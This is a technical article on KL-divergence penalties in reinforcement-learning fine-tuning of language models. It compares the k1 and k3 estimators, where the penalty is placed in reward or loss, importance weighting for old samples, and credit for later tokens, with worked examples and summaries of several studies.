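To find the optimum, raise the probability of one option slightly. The expected reward rises at the rate r(y), and the penalty falls at the rate β · π_ref(y)/π(y). At the optimum, the sum of these two rates must be the same for every option, or else moving probability from one to another would improve the objective. Calling this common value Λ and solving for the policy gives the forward KL optimum mentioned earlier:

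π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

At the forward KL optimum, options with equal rewards keep the proportions they had under the reference model, as they do at the reverse KL optimum π*. But forward KL suppresses low-reward options much more gently than π*, which weights each option's reference probability by exp(r/β). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Λ is at most 1 + β, so every option keeps at least β/(1 + β) of its reference probability, or 3.8% at β = 0.04.

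Suppose a whole response counts as one decision and the reference model is right once in a hundred attempts. At β = 0.04, π* is wrong about once in a billion attempts, while the forward KL optimum is wrong 4.0% of the time. Lowering β to 0.001 reduces the forward KL optimum's error rate to 0.1%. This weakens the test of the target view proposed earlier, which assumed that the target for right-or-wrong rewards hardly moves when β falls from 0.04 to 0.001. If the code penalizes forward KL, accuracy should rise by about four percentage points under the target view.

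Tang and Munos confirmed in simulations that training with k3 in the loss approaches the forward KL optimum. They used 100 options with random rewards, started the policy at the reference model and repeated each experiment 100 times. With the reverse KL gradient, the policy moved toward π* and got closer when each update used more samples. With k3 in the loss, the policy's distance from π* levelled off no matter how many samples each update used, while its distance from the forward KL optimum kept shrinking.

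For language models, this optimum is only a guide because the policy generates the text before each token. Using k3 in the loss therefore does not minimize the forward KL between distributions over whole responses.

### Samples from an older policy

The averages above are taken over samples from the current policy, π. When an algorithm reuses a batch for several updates, the samples come from an older policy, π_old, and those averages no longer hold. The standard correction is to multiply each sample's contribution by an importance weight, w = π/π_old, which compensates for tokens that π_old produces more or less often than π.

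PPO multiplies the advantage by this ratio, so a penalty in the reward automatically gets the weight, along with PPO's clipping. GRPO does not apply the weight to its KL term. If Y had a probability of 0.2 under π_old and now has 0.1, it appears twice as often in the batch as it would under the current policy, and its average contribution to k3's pull is −0.6 instead of −0.3. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* notes that k2 in the loss also becomes biased, though generally less than k1 or k3.

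The effect on k1 in the loss is worse, because its average gradient is no longer zero. Minimizing k1 on a fixed batch makes the tokens in that batch less likely, which pushes the policy away from π_old in the direction it has already started to move. The estimated KL can then fall below zero, as it did in an ablation in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*.

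Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, identify the missing weight as the error in GRPO's penalty and propose using w · k3 instead. This changes more than the treatment of old samples. If the software differentiates the weight as well as k3, the product rule gives

∇(w · k3) = w · (k3 + 1 − π_ref/π) · ∇log π = w · log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π

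which is the gradient of reverse KL. The weight supplies the missing score-function part. It does so even on fresh samples, where w equals 1 but its derivative is not zero, so code that replaces w with the number 1 goes back to forward KL.

### A bug or a legitimate choice

Tang and Munos call the use of k3 in the loss a bug rather than a design. k3 adds a control variate to k1, and their main argument is that the penalty's strength depends on λ, the multiple of the control variate that is added. Every λ gives an unbiased estimate of the KL, so the choice should affect only the noise. But in the loss, the average gradient comes entirely from the control variate, which was meant to be optional, and equals λ times the gradient of forward KL. With λ = 0, the penalty disappears. With λ = 0.578, the least noisy choice in the three-token example, it has 58% of its usual strength, and with a negative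 λ it pushes the policy away from the reference model.

Zhang and colleagues instead treat k3 as a divergence in its own right. They show that its average is exactly the unnormalized KL, a generalization for distributions that need not sum to one:

Σ π · log(π/π_ref) + Σ (π_ref − π)

The second sum is zero for ordinary probabilities, which is why k3 has the correct average. In their view, forward and reverse KL are both reasonable penalties, normalized or unnormalized, and each needs a loss whose gradient matches it. This supports choosing forward KL deliberately, but it doesn't show that GRPO's code correctly implements reverse KL. Their correction to GRPO produces the reverse KL gradient.

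The two papers agree on most of the algebra but differ on what the code is supposed to do. DeepSeekMath presents the penalty as the divergence of the policy from the reference model and k3 as an unbiased estimator of it. For that purpose, k3 in the loss is a bug, because its gradient is biased even though its value is not. A developer could still choose a forward KL penalty on purpose, to stop the policy from abandoning what the reference model would say. Liu and colleagues also regard the gradient as biased, but they allow that its weaker pull on tokens the policy has made more likely may help when a milder constraint is wanted late in training. Shah and colleagues found k3 in the loss stable, though less effective than k1 in the reward.

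The bug is a problem for the target view as applied to GRPO, because the closed form π* describes a penalty that the code does not apply. The brake view is less affected, because for a single decision k3 in the loss still pulls toward the reference model on average. But it has to account for the fact that the pull on tokens the policy has made more likely than the reference model does soon stops increasing.

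## What estimator choice changes in practice

The algebra predicts that k1 in the loss will only add noise, and that k3 in the reward can push the policy away from the reference model. Shah and colleagues tested both predictions, along with the two placements that should work. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 competition mathematics problems in the MATH training set, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The main runs used only fresh samples, with five responses of up to 1,024 tokens per prompt.

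### Four placements on real models

| Placement | Fresh samples | Samples from an older policy |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in loss | Unstable at several values of β | Unstable |
| k3 in reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Unstable |
| k3 in loss | Stable | Stable |
| k1 in reward | Stable, with higher scores than k3 in loss | Stable, with higher scores than k3 in loss |
| No penalty | Stable | Unstable |

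At β = 1, k1 in the loss lowers every token's advantage by as much as the reward for a correct answer, and this shift averages out only over many samples. Qwen trained stably at β = 0.05 but not at 1 (the paper is inconsistent about 0.1), and its stable runs performed much like runs without a penalty. Llama was unstable at every value except 0.1. If the penalty's noise were the only cause of the instability, Llama should have been more stable at 0.05 than at 0.1, so chance probably played some part.

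Of the two stable placements, k1 in the reward scored higher than k3 in the loss at β = 0.05. Qwen's scores were 6.21% higher on two mathematics tests and 19.06% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama's were 15.94% higher in mathematics and 3.65% higher in the sciences. These are relative gains, so a 19.06% gain would turn a score of 40% into 47.6%. Raising β lowered scores with both placements.

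Shah and colleagues also put the estimate in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient. After 150 steps at β = 0.1, k1 in the reward performed best on mathematics, and k3 in both places performed best on the sciences. Every version with the correct average gradient performed better than k3 in the loss.

These results favour the correct gradient, but they don't show which part of it helps. k1 in the reward penalizes reverse KL, whereas k3 in the loss penalizes forward KL. k1 in the reward also accounts for how a token affects the divergence of the text after it. The study didn't test k2 in the loss, which would have changed only the direction of the KL.

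The runs with older samples used asynchronous training, in which some processors generate responses while others update the model, so samples can be many updates old. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a number puzzle, at lag settings of 5, 10 and 20, and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at a lag setting of 10. Where training was unstable without a penalty, using either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilized it, and on Countdown a β of 0.005 was enough. But when Qwen3-4B-Instruct learned to predict the inputs and outputs of programs from fresh samples, it did best with no penalty. This fits the earlier suggestion that the penalty is most useful as a stabilizer when samples are old.

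### Whether equal β meant equal strength

The comparison between placements is fair only if the same β gives penalties of similar strength. If one program sums the log-ratios over a 1,000-token response and another averages them, the second penalty is 1,000 times weaker at the same β.

Shah and colleagues avoid this mismatch. Their in-reward penalty is a sum over the response, and they divide the per-token objective by the number of tokens in the batch. This division scales the reward and the penalty equally, so it doesn't change the balance between them. They also compute each advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other responses to the prompt, without dividing by the standard deviation, so standardization doesn't inflate the in-reward penalty.

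Even so, the same β can have different effects, because a token's penalty in the loss depends only on its own log-ratio, while a penalty in the reward gives every token the total for the whole response. If a 500-token response has a total log-ratio of 10 nats, the in-reward penalty at β = 0.05 subtracts 0.5 from its reward, half the value of a correct answer. With k3 in the loss, the same β can subtract at most 0.05 for a token whose probability has risen.

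Much of this difference averages out. A token cannot affect the log-ratios before it, and subtracting the other responses' average removes what the responses have in common. The remaining difference is the token's effect on the divergence later in the response.

In the two-token example from the first section, the policy gives A a probability of 0.8 at the first position, and the reference model gives it 0.5. The KL at that position alone pulls down the log-odds of A at a rate of 0.222. Writing A also leads to a second position where the KL is 0.368 instead of zero, which adds 0.059 to the pull, for a total of 0.281. With k3 in the loss, the pull is 0.300. The loss placement therefore pulls slightly harder here at the same β, even though it omits the second token's contribution.

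So k1 in the reward may have scored higher partly because it was the milder penalty. Scores rose as β fell, and 0.05 was the smallest positive value in the main runs, so k3 in the loss might have scored as well at a lower β. Shah and colleagues found that forward KL from the reference model stayed lower with k3 in the loss. That could mean that k3 constrained the policy more strongly, or it could just reflect the divergence that k3 penalizes. They don't think the lower KL explains the difference in scores.

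### Near the reference model and far from it

Tang and Munos avoided having to choose a single β by plotting reward against the sequence KL from the reference model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the same MATH problems. k3 in the loss and the correct reverse KL gradient gave similar curves at β = 0.001, and generally at other values too. k1 in the loss needed the most KL to reach a given reward. With the placements that work, a larger β gave more reward for the same KL, much as Gao and colleagues found for the proxy reward.

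Their second experiment had no reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on its own responses to minimize its KL to a 70-billion-parameter reference model. Applying the correct gradient token by token steadily reduced the KL, while putting k3 in the loss made little progress.

The distance between the policy and the reference can explain why the estimators behaved alike in one experiment and differently in the other. When a token's log-ratio, u, is small, reverse KL and k3 in the loss pull on it almost equally hard, because their multipliers differ by a fraction of about u/2. The KL per token is roughly the average of u²/2, so a policy that is 0.005 nats per token from the reference (2.5 nats over a 500-token sequence) has a typical log-ratio of 0.1, and the multipliers differ by about 5%. But at u = −3, the multiplier is −3 for reverse KL and −19 for k3.

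In distillation, the small model starts far from the large one, so log-ratios of this size are much more common. With only four samples per gradient, k3's rare but very large corrections also make the updates noisy. Measuring the results by reverse KL also puts k3 at a disadvantage, because k3 in the loss follows the token-level gradient of forward KL. For the 8-billion-parameter runs, Tang and Munos only speculate that distance from the reference explains the results. They expect the choice of divergence to matter more in long training runs that move far from the reference, but they did not test this.

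Distance from the reference alone doesn't explain the gap that Shah and colleagues found, because their larger coefficients should have kept the policy closer to the reference. But two runs can end at different points on the same reward-KL curve. In that case, a gap between them at equal β disappears when reward is plotted against KL.

The gradients of the two penalties differ by about β · u²/2 per token, where β is the penalty weight and u is the log-ratio. At the optimum, log-ratios shrink roughly in proportion to 1/β, so a larger β would narrow this difference. But a short run may stop long before the optimum, while its log-ratios still depend mostly on how long it has trained. In that case a larger β widens the difference, and raising β from 0.001 to 0.05 would make it fifty times as large.

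The distillation experiment also tested the effect of a token on later text. In place of separate token gradients, Tang and Munos used the gradient of the sequence KL:

Σ_t (sum of the log-ratios from token t onward) · ∇log π(a_t | s_t)

The simplest version of the sequence gradient gives every token the total log-ratio of the response, including the log-ratios of earlier tokens. This still reduced the KL faster than the token-by-token gradient. Leaving out the earlier log-ratios, as in the formula, reduced the KL even faster, and so did subtracting the average total of the other samples. Part of the advantage of k1 in the reward could therefore come from counting later tokens, at least when the policy is far from the reference.

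### Correcting for old samples

The importance weight w = π/π_old, which GRPO leaves out of its k3 penalty, follows from the average that the penalty is supposed to estimate. Multiplying and dividing by π_old gives

Σ π · k3 = Σ π_old · (π/π_old) · k3

The right side is an average over old samples of w · k3, the penalty that Zhang and colleagues propose.

The three-token example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the batch came from a policy that gave X, Y and Z probabilities of 0.45, 0.2 and 0.35, and the current policy gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The last three columns show the average change in each token's score after one step, as in the previous section.

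| Penalty in the loss | Average value | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k3 without the weight | 0.413 | −0.391 | +0.567 | −0.176 |
| w · k3, with w held fixed | 0.261 | −0.250 | +0.300 | −0.050 |
| w · k3, with w differentiated | 0.261 | −0.216 | +0.165 | +0.051 |

Without the weight w, the estimate is 58% above the true KL of 0.261, and the pull on Y is more than three times as strong as under reverse KL. With the weight, the changes are the same as on fresh samples. They match forward KL if the code holds w fixed and reverse KL if it differentiates w.

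This correction is exact only for the choice of the next token. The text before that token also came from the older policy, and correcting for it requires multiplying together the weights of all the earlier tokens. Shah and colleagues point out that the weight for a whole response varies too much to be practical when responses are long. If the logarithm of each token's weight varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the logarithm of the product over 1,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 1.58, so an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the weight by about five.

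PPO also has a smaller error. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, explain that common implementations multiply the log-ratio of π_old to π_ref by w. On average, this gives KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π_old), which is 0.225 in the example instead of 0.261. The subtracted term, KL(π‖π_old), is the distance from the last policy, which PPO's clipping already limits.

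Zhang and colleagues built the correct weights into a family of algorithms called regularized policy gradient (RPG). They trained Qwen3-4B for 400 steps with β = 0.0001 and responses of up to about 8,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the end of training, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Method | 2024 AIME | 2025 AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5 | 33.5 |
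| DAPO, no KL penalty | 54.4 | 44.7 |
| RPG-REINFORCE, forward KL | 59.1 | 48.3 |
| RPG-REINFORCE, reverse KL | 57.1 | 50.7 |

The best reverse KL checkpoint scored 52% on the 2025 exam, compared with 47% for the official Qwen3-4B-Instruct model. The gains were smaller on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the best RPG checkpoint scored 16.7% on the 2024 exam and the best baseline scored 15.1%. That is a difference of about half a problem on a 30-problem exam.

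These results are weak evidence that the importance weight itself helps. RPG also changes the clipping, and its reference is π_old, which it periodically replaces with the current policy, so the penalty measures distance from a recent policy rather than from the initial model. The ablations vary the clipping range, β and the reference updates, but none removes only the weight. The forward and reverse versions each did better on one exam, which is unsurprising given the small β and nearby reference.

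DeepSeek-V3.2 nevertheless uses the correction in large-scale training, multiplying k3 by the same ratio of current to old probabilities. This also deals with the instability that DeepSeek attributed to k3, since the reverse KL multiplier is far smaller for tokens that the policy has made rare. But DeepSeek made other changes in the same recipe, so the model's success doesn't show how much the correction contributed. Training GRPO with and without the correction, at several batch ages and with everything else fixed, would provide an estimate.

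### Less noisy estimates

A gradient that is correct on average can still be noisy. Most code uses only the log-ratio of the token that the policy happened to sample, even though the model has already computed a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Amini and colleagues use all of these probabilities. They sample a response as usual, but at each position they compute the exact KL between the two next-token distributions and add up the results:

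Σ_t KL(π(· | s_t) ‖ π_ref(· | s_t))

This is an example of Rao-Blackwellization, which replaces a random quantity with its average given part of the randomness. It leaves the expected value unchanged and never increases the variance. The estimate cannot be negative, because each term is a KL divergence.

In the two-token example, the sum of the sampled log-ratios has a standard deviation of 0.917 around the true KL of 0.487. The Rao-Blackwellized estimate is 0.561 if the first token is A and 0.193 if it is B, so its standard deviation is 0.147. The remaining noise comes from sampling the text itself, so computing the next-token KL exactly cannot remove it.

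The improvement was smaller on real text. Amini and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and measured its KL from the original model, drawing 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts. The average KL was 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11, about as much as it would from doubling the number of samples. An estimator of the k3 type did much worse, averaging 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. But it used the probability ratio of whole responses, which can be far more extreme than the token ratios in GRPO, so this result doesn't apply to GRPO's penalty.

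For training, they derived a matching gradient. At each position, it multiplies the log-ratio for each possible next token by the gradient of the log-probability of the text up to and including that token, then averages the products. The earlier text is included because it determines which positions the policy reaches. Code that only differentiates the exact KL at each position omits the earlier text's contribution, which is 0.059 of the total pull of 0.281 in the two-token example.

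Over five repeated runs, reward and KL varied much less with the new estimator than with sampled log-ratios. Amini and colleagues then trained 18 models with each estimator, with β between 0.01 and 0.1, and looked for those that no other model beat on both reward and KL. Of these models, 76% used the new estimator, as did 95% of those with a KL below 5 nats. This is good evidence that noise in the penalty can affect the result of training, though the experiments covered only a small model with one simple reward.

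Amini and colleagues warn against simply replacing PPO's sampled log-ratio with an exact average under π_old when training on old samples. The result is biased because the average covers every token using the old probabilities, and PPO's weight corrects only for the sampled token.

The extra arithmetic is small compared with running the model, but storing the probabilities can take a lot of memory. A response of 8,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 150,000 needs 1.2 billion probabilities from each model. Top-k KL needs less memory because it computes the sum exactly for only the k most probable tokens. The simplest way to estimate the rest is to add the sampled token's log-ratio whenever that token is outside the top k, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

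In the three-token example, the policy's top two tokens, X and Z, together contribute 0.400 to the KL. Y contributes −0.139, so the correct total is 0.261, and dropping Y would make the estimate 53% too high. Estimating Y's contribution from samples gives the right average with a standard deviation of 0.416, compared with 0.609 for k1.

The choice of top tokens also depends on the divergence. Forward KL weights each token by its probability under the reference model, so Y is the largest contributor even though it is the policy's least likely token. A top-k estimate of forward KL should therefore take its tokens from the reference model. Otherwise, it may include only by chance the tokens to which the policy now gives almost no probability.

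Zhang and Ba got a modest gain from a top-k estimate of reverse KL in their search task. The gain could come from less noise, a different gradient, or both.

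## The penalty as the only signal at every token

When a response receives a single score at its end, the KL penalty is the only reward that varies from token to token. For example, a four-token response might have a final reward of 1, β = 0.1 and log-ratios of 0, 2, −0.5 and 0.1. If the penalty is part of the reward, each token receives −0.1 times its log-ratio, and the last token also receives the final reward of 1.

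| Token | Log-ratio | Reward at this token | Sum of rewards from this token onward | Final reward minus this token's own penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.20 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.05 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The sum of rewards from a token onward is its return-to-go. A penalty in the loss instead uses each token's own log-ratio, as in the last column. The two differ most for the first token. The policy and the reference model give that token the same probability, so its own penalty is zero, but its return-to-go is only 0.84 because the policy drifted from the reference on later tokens. We can't tell from a single response whether the first token caused that drift, but the average return-to-go over many responses reflects any effect it has.

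### Charging a token for later drift

Write ℓ_t for the log-ratio at position t, so that the sequence KL is the average of Σ_t ℓ_t over the policy's responses. A change in the weights alters both the log-ratios and the responses that the policy samples. The first effect averages zero, as it did for a single token. The second gives

∇KL = E[(Σ_j ℓ_j) · (Σ_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t))]

Multiplying out the brackets pairs every log-ratio with every token. When j is earlier than t, the text before position t already fixes ℓ_j, and ∇log π(a_t | s_t) averages zero over the next token, so the pair vanishes. The remaining pairs form two groups:

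∇KL = E[Σ_t ℓ_t · ∇log π(a_t | s_t)] + E[Σ_t (Σ_{j>t} ℓ_j) · ∇log π(a_t | s_t)]

Tang and Munos identify the first part as the sum of the token-level KL gradients, with the preceding text held fixed. The second part, which a per-token loss leaves out, is the effect of each token on the divergence of the text after it. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* proves that other penalties based on the token's probability ratio also leave out the corresponding part of their gradients. For k3, the full gradient would multiply ∇log π by the sum of the token's own log-ratio and all later k3 values.

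The omission can change the final policy. Suppose a response has two tokens, and the reference model starts with A or B equally often. After A, it gives the correct second token 1% of the time, and after B, 50% of the time. At β = 0.1, both versions of the gradient lead to a policy that is correct more than 99% of the time. With the full gradient, the policy starts with A in 2% of responses, which matches the optimum π*. With the per-token gradient, it starts with A in 49% of them. The second token adds about 4.6 nats of KL after A and 0.7 after B, but the per-token gradient ignores that difference when updating the first token's probabilities. The sequence KL ends at 2.6 nats with the per-token gradient and 1.4 with the full gradient.

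This is a problem for the target view, because a per-token loss can fail to reach π* even when it follows the reverse KL gradient at every token. The penalty would still work as a brake, although it would allow more drift than the same accuracy requires.

Including later drift makes the gradient estimate noisier. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, where a student model is trained to match a teacher. They multiplied each later log-ratio by a discount factor γ once for every token of distance, so γ = 0 gives the per-token gradient and γ = 1 gives the full one. For a response of T tokens, their worst-case bound on the variance grows as T² for the per-token version and as T⁴ for the full one. The typical gap in variance should be much smaller. If the log-ratios were independent noise, the full version's variance would be about T/2 times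 that of the per-token version, or 500 times for a thousand tokens.

In their toy experiment, larger values of γ generally made the gradient noisier, and at γ = 1 the policy drifted instead of moving steadily toward its target. When Tang and Munos distilled a large language model into a small one, however, the full gradient reduced the KL faster. Which version works better probably depends on response length and the number of samples.

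### What a value function adds

PPO's value function can reduce this noise. It predicts later penalties as well as the final score, so a token's advantage can use the expected later penalties instead of those in one sampled response. Its predictions can also reflect progress toward a correct answer before the response ends.

Suppose the value function predicts a future reward of 0.4 before each of the first two tokens in the four-token example, 0.9 before the third and 0.95 before the fourth. The simplest advantage is the token's reward plus the change in the prediction, where the prediction after the last token is zero. The four advantages are then 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.04. The second token has the largest penalty but also the largest advantage, because the response is much more likely to succeed after it.

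In PPO, the penalty is the only reward that varies between tokens before the end of the response, but their advantages can also differ for other reasons if the value function is accurate. GRPO has no value function, so when the penalty is in the loss, only the penalty makes it treat the tokens of a freshly sampled response differently.

### What the log-ratio measures

The log-ratio measures how far the policy has moved on a token, not whether the token helped. A helpful reasoning step and an inconsequential change of wording can have the same log-ratio, and a token that is unlikely under both models can have a log-ratio of zero.

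At the optimum π*, the log-ratio reflects a token's usefulness, because β times the log-ratio equals the change in V, the value that determines the target for each token. The penalty then exactly cancels the token's gain, so every response ends with the same penalized reward. Before training reaches the optimum, a large log-ratio may instead reflect chance, a flaw in the reward or a side effect of learning something else.

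A token's probability can be only weakly related to its usefulness, as the first token of a response shows. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin with each of their 20 most probable first tokens and measured how often the answers were correct. The base version of Gemma4-31B, an open-weight model, answered 70.0% of grade-school mathematics problems correctly when it began with the most probable token and 55.3% when it began with the twentieth. The instruction-tuned version put nearly all its probability on one first token, yet its accuracy was almost the same whichever of the 20 it began with.

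A penalty toward the base model would therefore discourage some first tokens that are worse. If the reference were the instruction-tuned model instead, the penalty would mostly discourage harmless tokens. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the policy raises this to 0.5, the log-ratio is 6.2. At β = 0.1, the penalty for choosing that token is 0.62, more than half the reward for a correct answer, even if the choice doesn't affect accuracy.

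### Groups in which every response gets the same score

GRPO computes each response's advantage by comparing its reward with the rewards of the others in its group, so when all the responses are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. If the penalty is in the loss, the only remaining gradient on that prompt comes from the penalty, which pulls the model toward the reference model. Such groups are common on very easy and very hard prompts. With eight responses per prompt, a model that is right 95% of the time gets all eight right in 66% of groups, and one that is right 1% of the time gets all eight wrong in 92% of groups.

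When all responses in a group get the same reward, the reward contributes no gradient to counteract the penalty's pull toward the reference model, though that pull is weak at a small β. As more problems become easy, a growing share of the batch contributes only this pull. DAPO's filter replaces these prompts, which also removes the penalty's gradient on them. NVIDIA's ProRL recipe combines that filter with a penalty, so its penalty acts on prompts with mixed results.

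Putting the penalty in the reward creates a different problem if the code divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two responses are both correct, and their total log-ratios are 5.0 and 5.2.

| β | Reward after penalty, first response | Reward after penalty, second response | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.01 | +1 and −1 |
| 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.9948 | 0.0001 | +1 and −1 |

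The reward difference and the standard deviation are both proportional to β, so β cancels. A gap of 0.002 or 20 nats would give the same advantages. Training treats the first response as right and the second as wrong, though the first may simply be shorter. Code often adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this hardly helps here. With a constant of 10⁻⁶, the advantages at β = 0.001 would still be about +0.99 and −0.99.

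In a group where half the answers are right, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so at β = 0.001 one nat changes the advantage by 0.002. In the two-response example, a gap of 0.2 nats makes the advantages differ by 2, or 10 per nat, which is 5,000 times as much. Lowering β doesn't remove this amplification unless β is set to exactly zero.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* describes a more general effect of the division. For right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, the division multiplies the gradient of p, the chance of a correct answer, by 1/√(p(1 − p)). GRPO therefore maximizes 2 arcsin √p instead of p, which gives extra weight to very hard and very easy prompts. The multiplier is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01. It also applies to a penalty inside the reward.

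The paper's runs with the penalty in the reward collapsed at all three model sizes. Shah and colleagues found that placement stable and effective, but they did not divide by the standard deviation. Although this contrast suggests that the division is the problem, the equal-score groups seem the more likely cause, because within a prompt that has mixed results the division scales the reward and the penalty by the same factor. Neither paper isolates the effect of the equal-score groups, which could be tested directly by dropping them while keeping the penalty in the reward.

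This placement also loses the token-by-token signal in GRPO, because the response's total penalty goes into the one advantage that all its tokens share.

### Adding the penalty after the advantage

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* proposes computing the advantage from the answer check alone and then subtracting the later log-ratios:

weight of token t = advantage of the response − β · Σ_{j≥t} ℓ_j

With an advantage of 1, the four-token response gets weights of 0.84, 0.84, 1.04 and 0.99, the same as its returns-to-go. In the group of two correct responses, both advantages are zero, and at β = 0.001 the first tokens get weights of −0.0050 and −0.0052, so β keeps its intended effect. The method needs only a running sum of log-ratios that the training code already has. PPO also applies its ratio and clipping to the correction as part of the advantage, which partly adjusts it for older samples.

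The researchers trained three Qwen3 base models on about 12,000 mathematics problems. They reported pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct, on six mathematics benchmarks. The averages below give each benchmark equal weight.

| Model size | Before training | No penalty | Penalty in loss | Future-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 36.2% | 49.5% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
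| 4 billion | 47.5% | 59.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| 30 billion | 55.6% | 64.6% | 61.8% | 72.6% |

The correction helped the largest model on all six benchmarks. On the 2025 AIME, that model scored 45.2% with the correction, compared with 27.5% without a penalty and 22.0% with an ordinary penalty in the loss. But at 4 billion parameters, the ordinary penalty did better on average and led by almost nine points on the AIME. The reported uncertainties come from resampling answers, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. These results are a good reason to try the correction, but not to expect it to help every model.

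The choice of estimator matters here because the correction assigns credit to each token based on the text after it. Later text can raise or lower a token's weight under k1, which can be positive or negative, but k3 is never negative, so summing it penalizes every token for having text after it. The researchers tried to offset this by subtracting the batch's average KL per token, multiplied by the number of tokens remaining. This did not improve performance overall, possibly because the average was too crude a prediction for any particular response.

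### Where the drift concentrates

How much this matters depends on where the log-ratios are large. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, looked for the tokens that determine whether an answer succeeds. They trained a small GPT-2 model (85 million parameters) to add numbers by writing out each step. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add numbers one or two digits longer than those it had been trained on, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer.

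Most errors came from what Vassoyan and colleagues call critical tokens, where a mistake almost always ruins the answer and the pretrained model is unusually uncertain. These tokens occurred where the model had to process the extra digit and was prone to treating the number as shorter.

To let the policy explore at these points, Vassoyan and colleagues multiplied each token's penalty by the reference model's certainty, raised to a power. Certainty is (H_max − H)/H_max, where H is the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution and H_max is the largest possible entropy. With a vocabulary of 20 characters, certainty is 1 when the reference model puts all its probability on one character, so the full penalty applies. If the probability is split evenly between two characters, certainty is 0.77, and a power of 10 reduces the penalty to 7% of its full value.

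A model pretrained on up to seven digits learned eight-digit addition much better with this weighted penalty. Its probability of choosing correctly at two critical tokens rose and stayed high, whereas under the ordinary penalty it often fell back to its starting value. The benefit held over a wide range of powers.

This is a clear example of the penalty undoing useful learning, though in a tiny model on a task with a fixed format. The reference model's certainty is also an imperfect guide to where the penalty does harm. If the reference model is evenly split between two tokens, always choosing one of them gives a KL divergence of 0.69 nats. Always choosing a token to which it gave 1% gives 4.6 nats. The penalty is therefore largest for corrections where the reference model gives high probability to a wrong token, and the weighting keeps the penalty high there.

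Evidence from larger models suggests that such corrections do occur. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained on checkable answers, one with DAPO and one with a GRPO recipe called SimpleRL. The team measured how far each trained model's predictions diverged from the base model's predictions at each token of the trained model's responses. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL with a maximum of 0.69 nats. It was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. DAPO changed some predictions the base model had been confident in, while SimpleRL's changes were more often to uncertain ones.

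The KL penalty cannot explain why DAPO changed the model at so few positions, because DAPO doesn't use one. Supervised training changed many more positions. Where DAPO did change the model substantially, the trained model's first choice was usually already among the base model's top three.

The team then tested how much these few positions mattered. While one model wrote a response, the other chose the token wherever their predictions diverged enough. These are the results on the 2024 AIME:

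| Model writing the response | Model choosing the divergent tokens | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | Below 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Above 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Below 8.5% |

A few token choices therefore account for most of the improvement. The average KL per token doesn't show this, and a per-token penalty is largest at many of the same positions. Most of the base model's substitutes looked reasonable to a reader, so plausibility is again a poor guide to a token's effect on the answer.

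The average divergence was highest near the beginning of a response and rose slightly again at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) found a similar early peak in a model trained directly on preference pairs with DPO. Early tokens also have the most text after them, so the part of the gradient that a per-token loss leaves out may be largest where the policy changes most.

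The size of the divergence is only a partial guide to which tokens are worth training on. In *Less is More*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained students to match a teacher on just the first 100 tokens of each response. This usually worked better than training on whole responses, and it reduced the divergence on later, untrained tokens by 30–40%. The early tokens had high KL and high entropy, but these two measures could not fully explain why choosing tokens by position worked. However, the Qwen Pilot Team got some improvement from weighting advantages by divergence.

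### When the KL term is the whole reward

On-policy distillation keeps the KL term and drops the task reward. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes this as a one-line change to reinforcement learning code that already has a KL penalty. The change replaces the reference model with a better model, the teacher. Each token's advantage is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.

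The relation to the usual objective is exact. *An RL View of OPD* (2026) adds and subtracts the log-probability of any reference model to obtain, at each token,

−KL(π‖π_teacher) = E[log(π_teacher/π_ref)] − KL(π‖π_ref)

This is the standard penalized objective at β = 1, with log(π_teacher/π_ref) as the reward. Substituting that reward into the formula for π* gives π* = π_teacher. Each token gets its own reward, unlike when the whole answer gets a single score.

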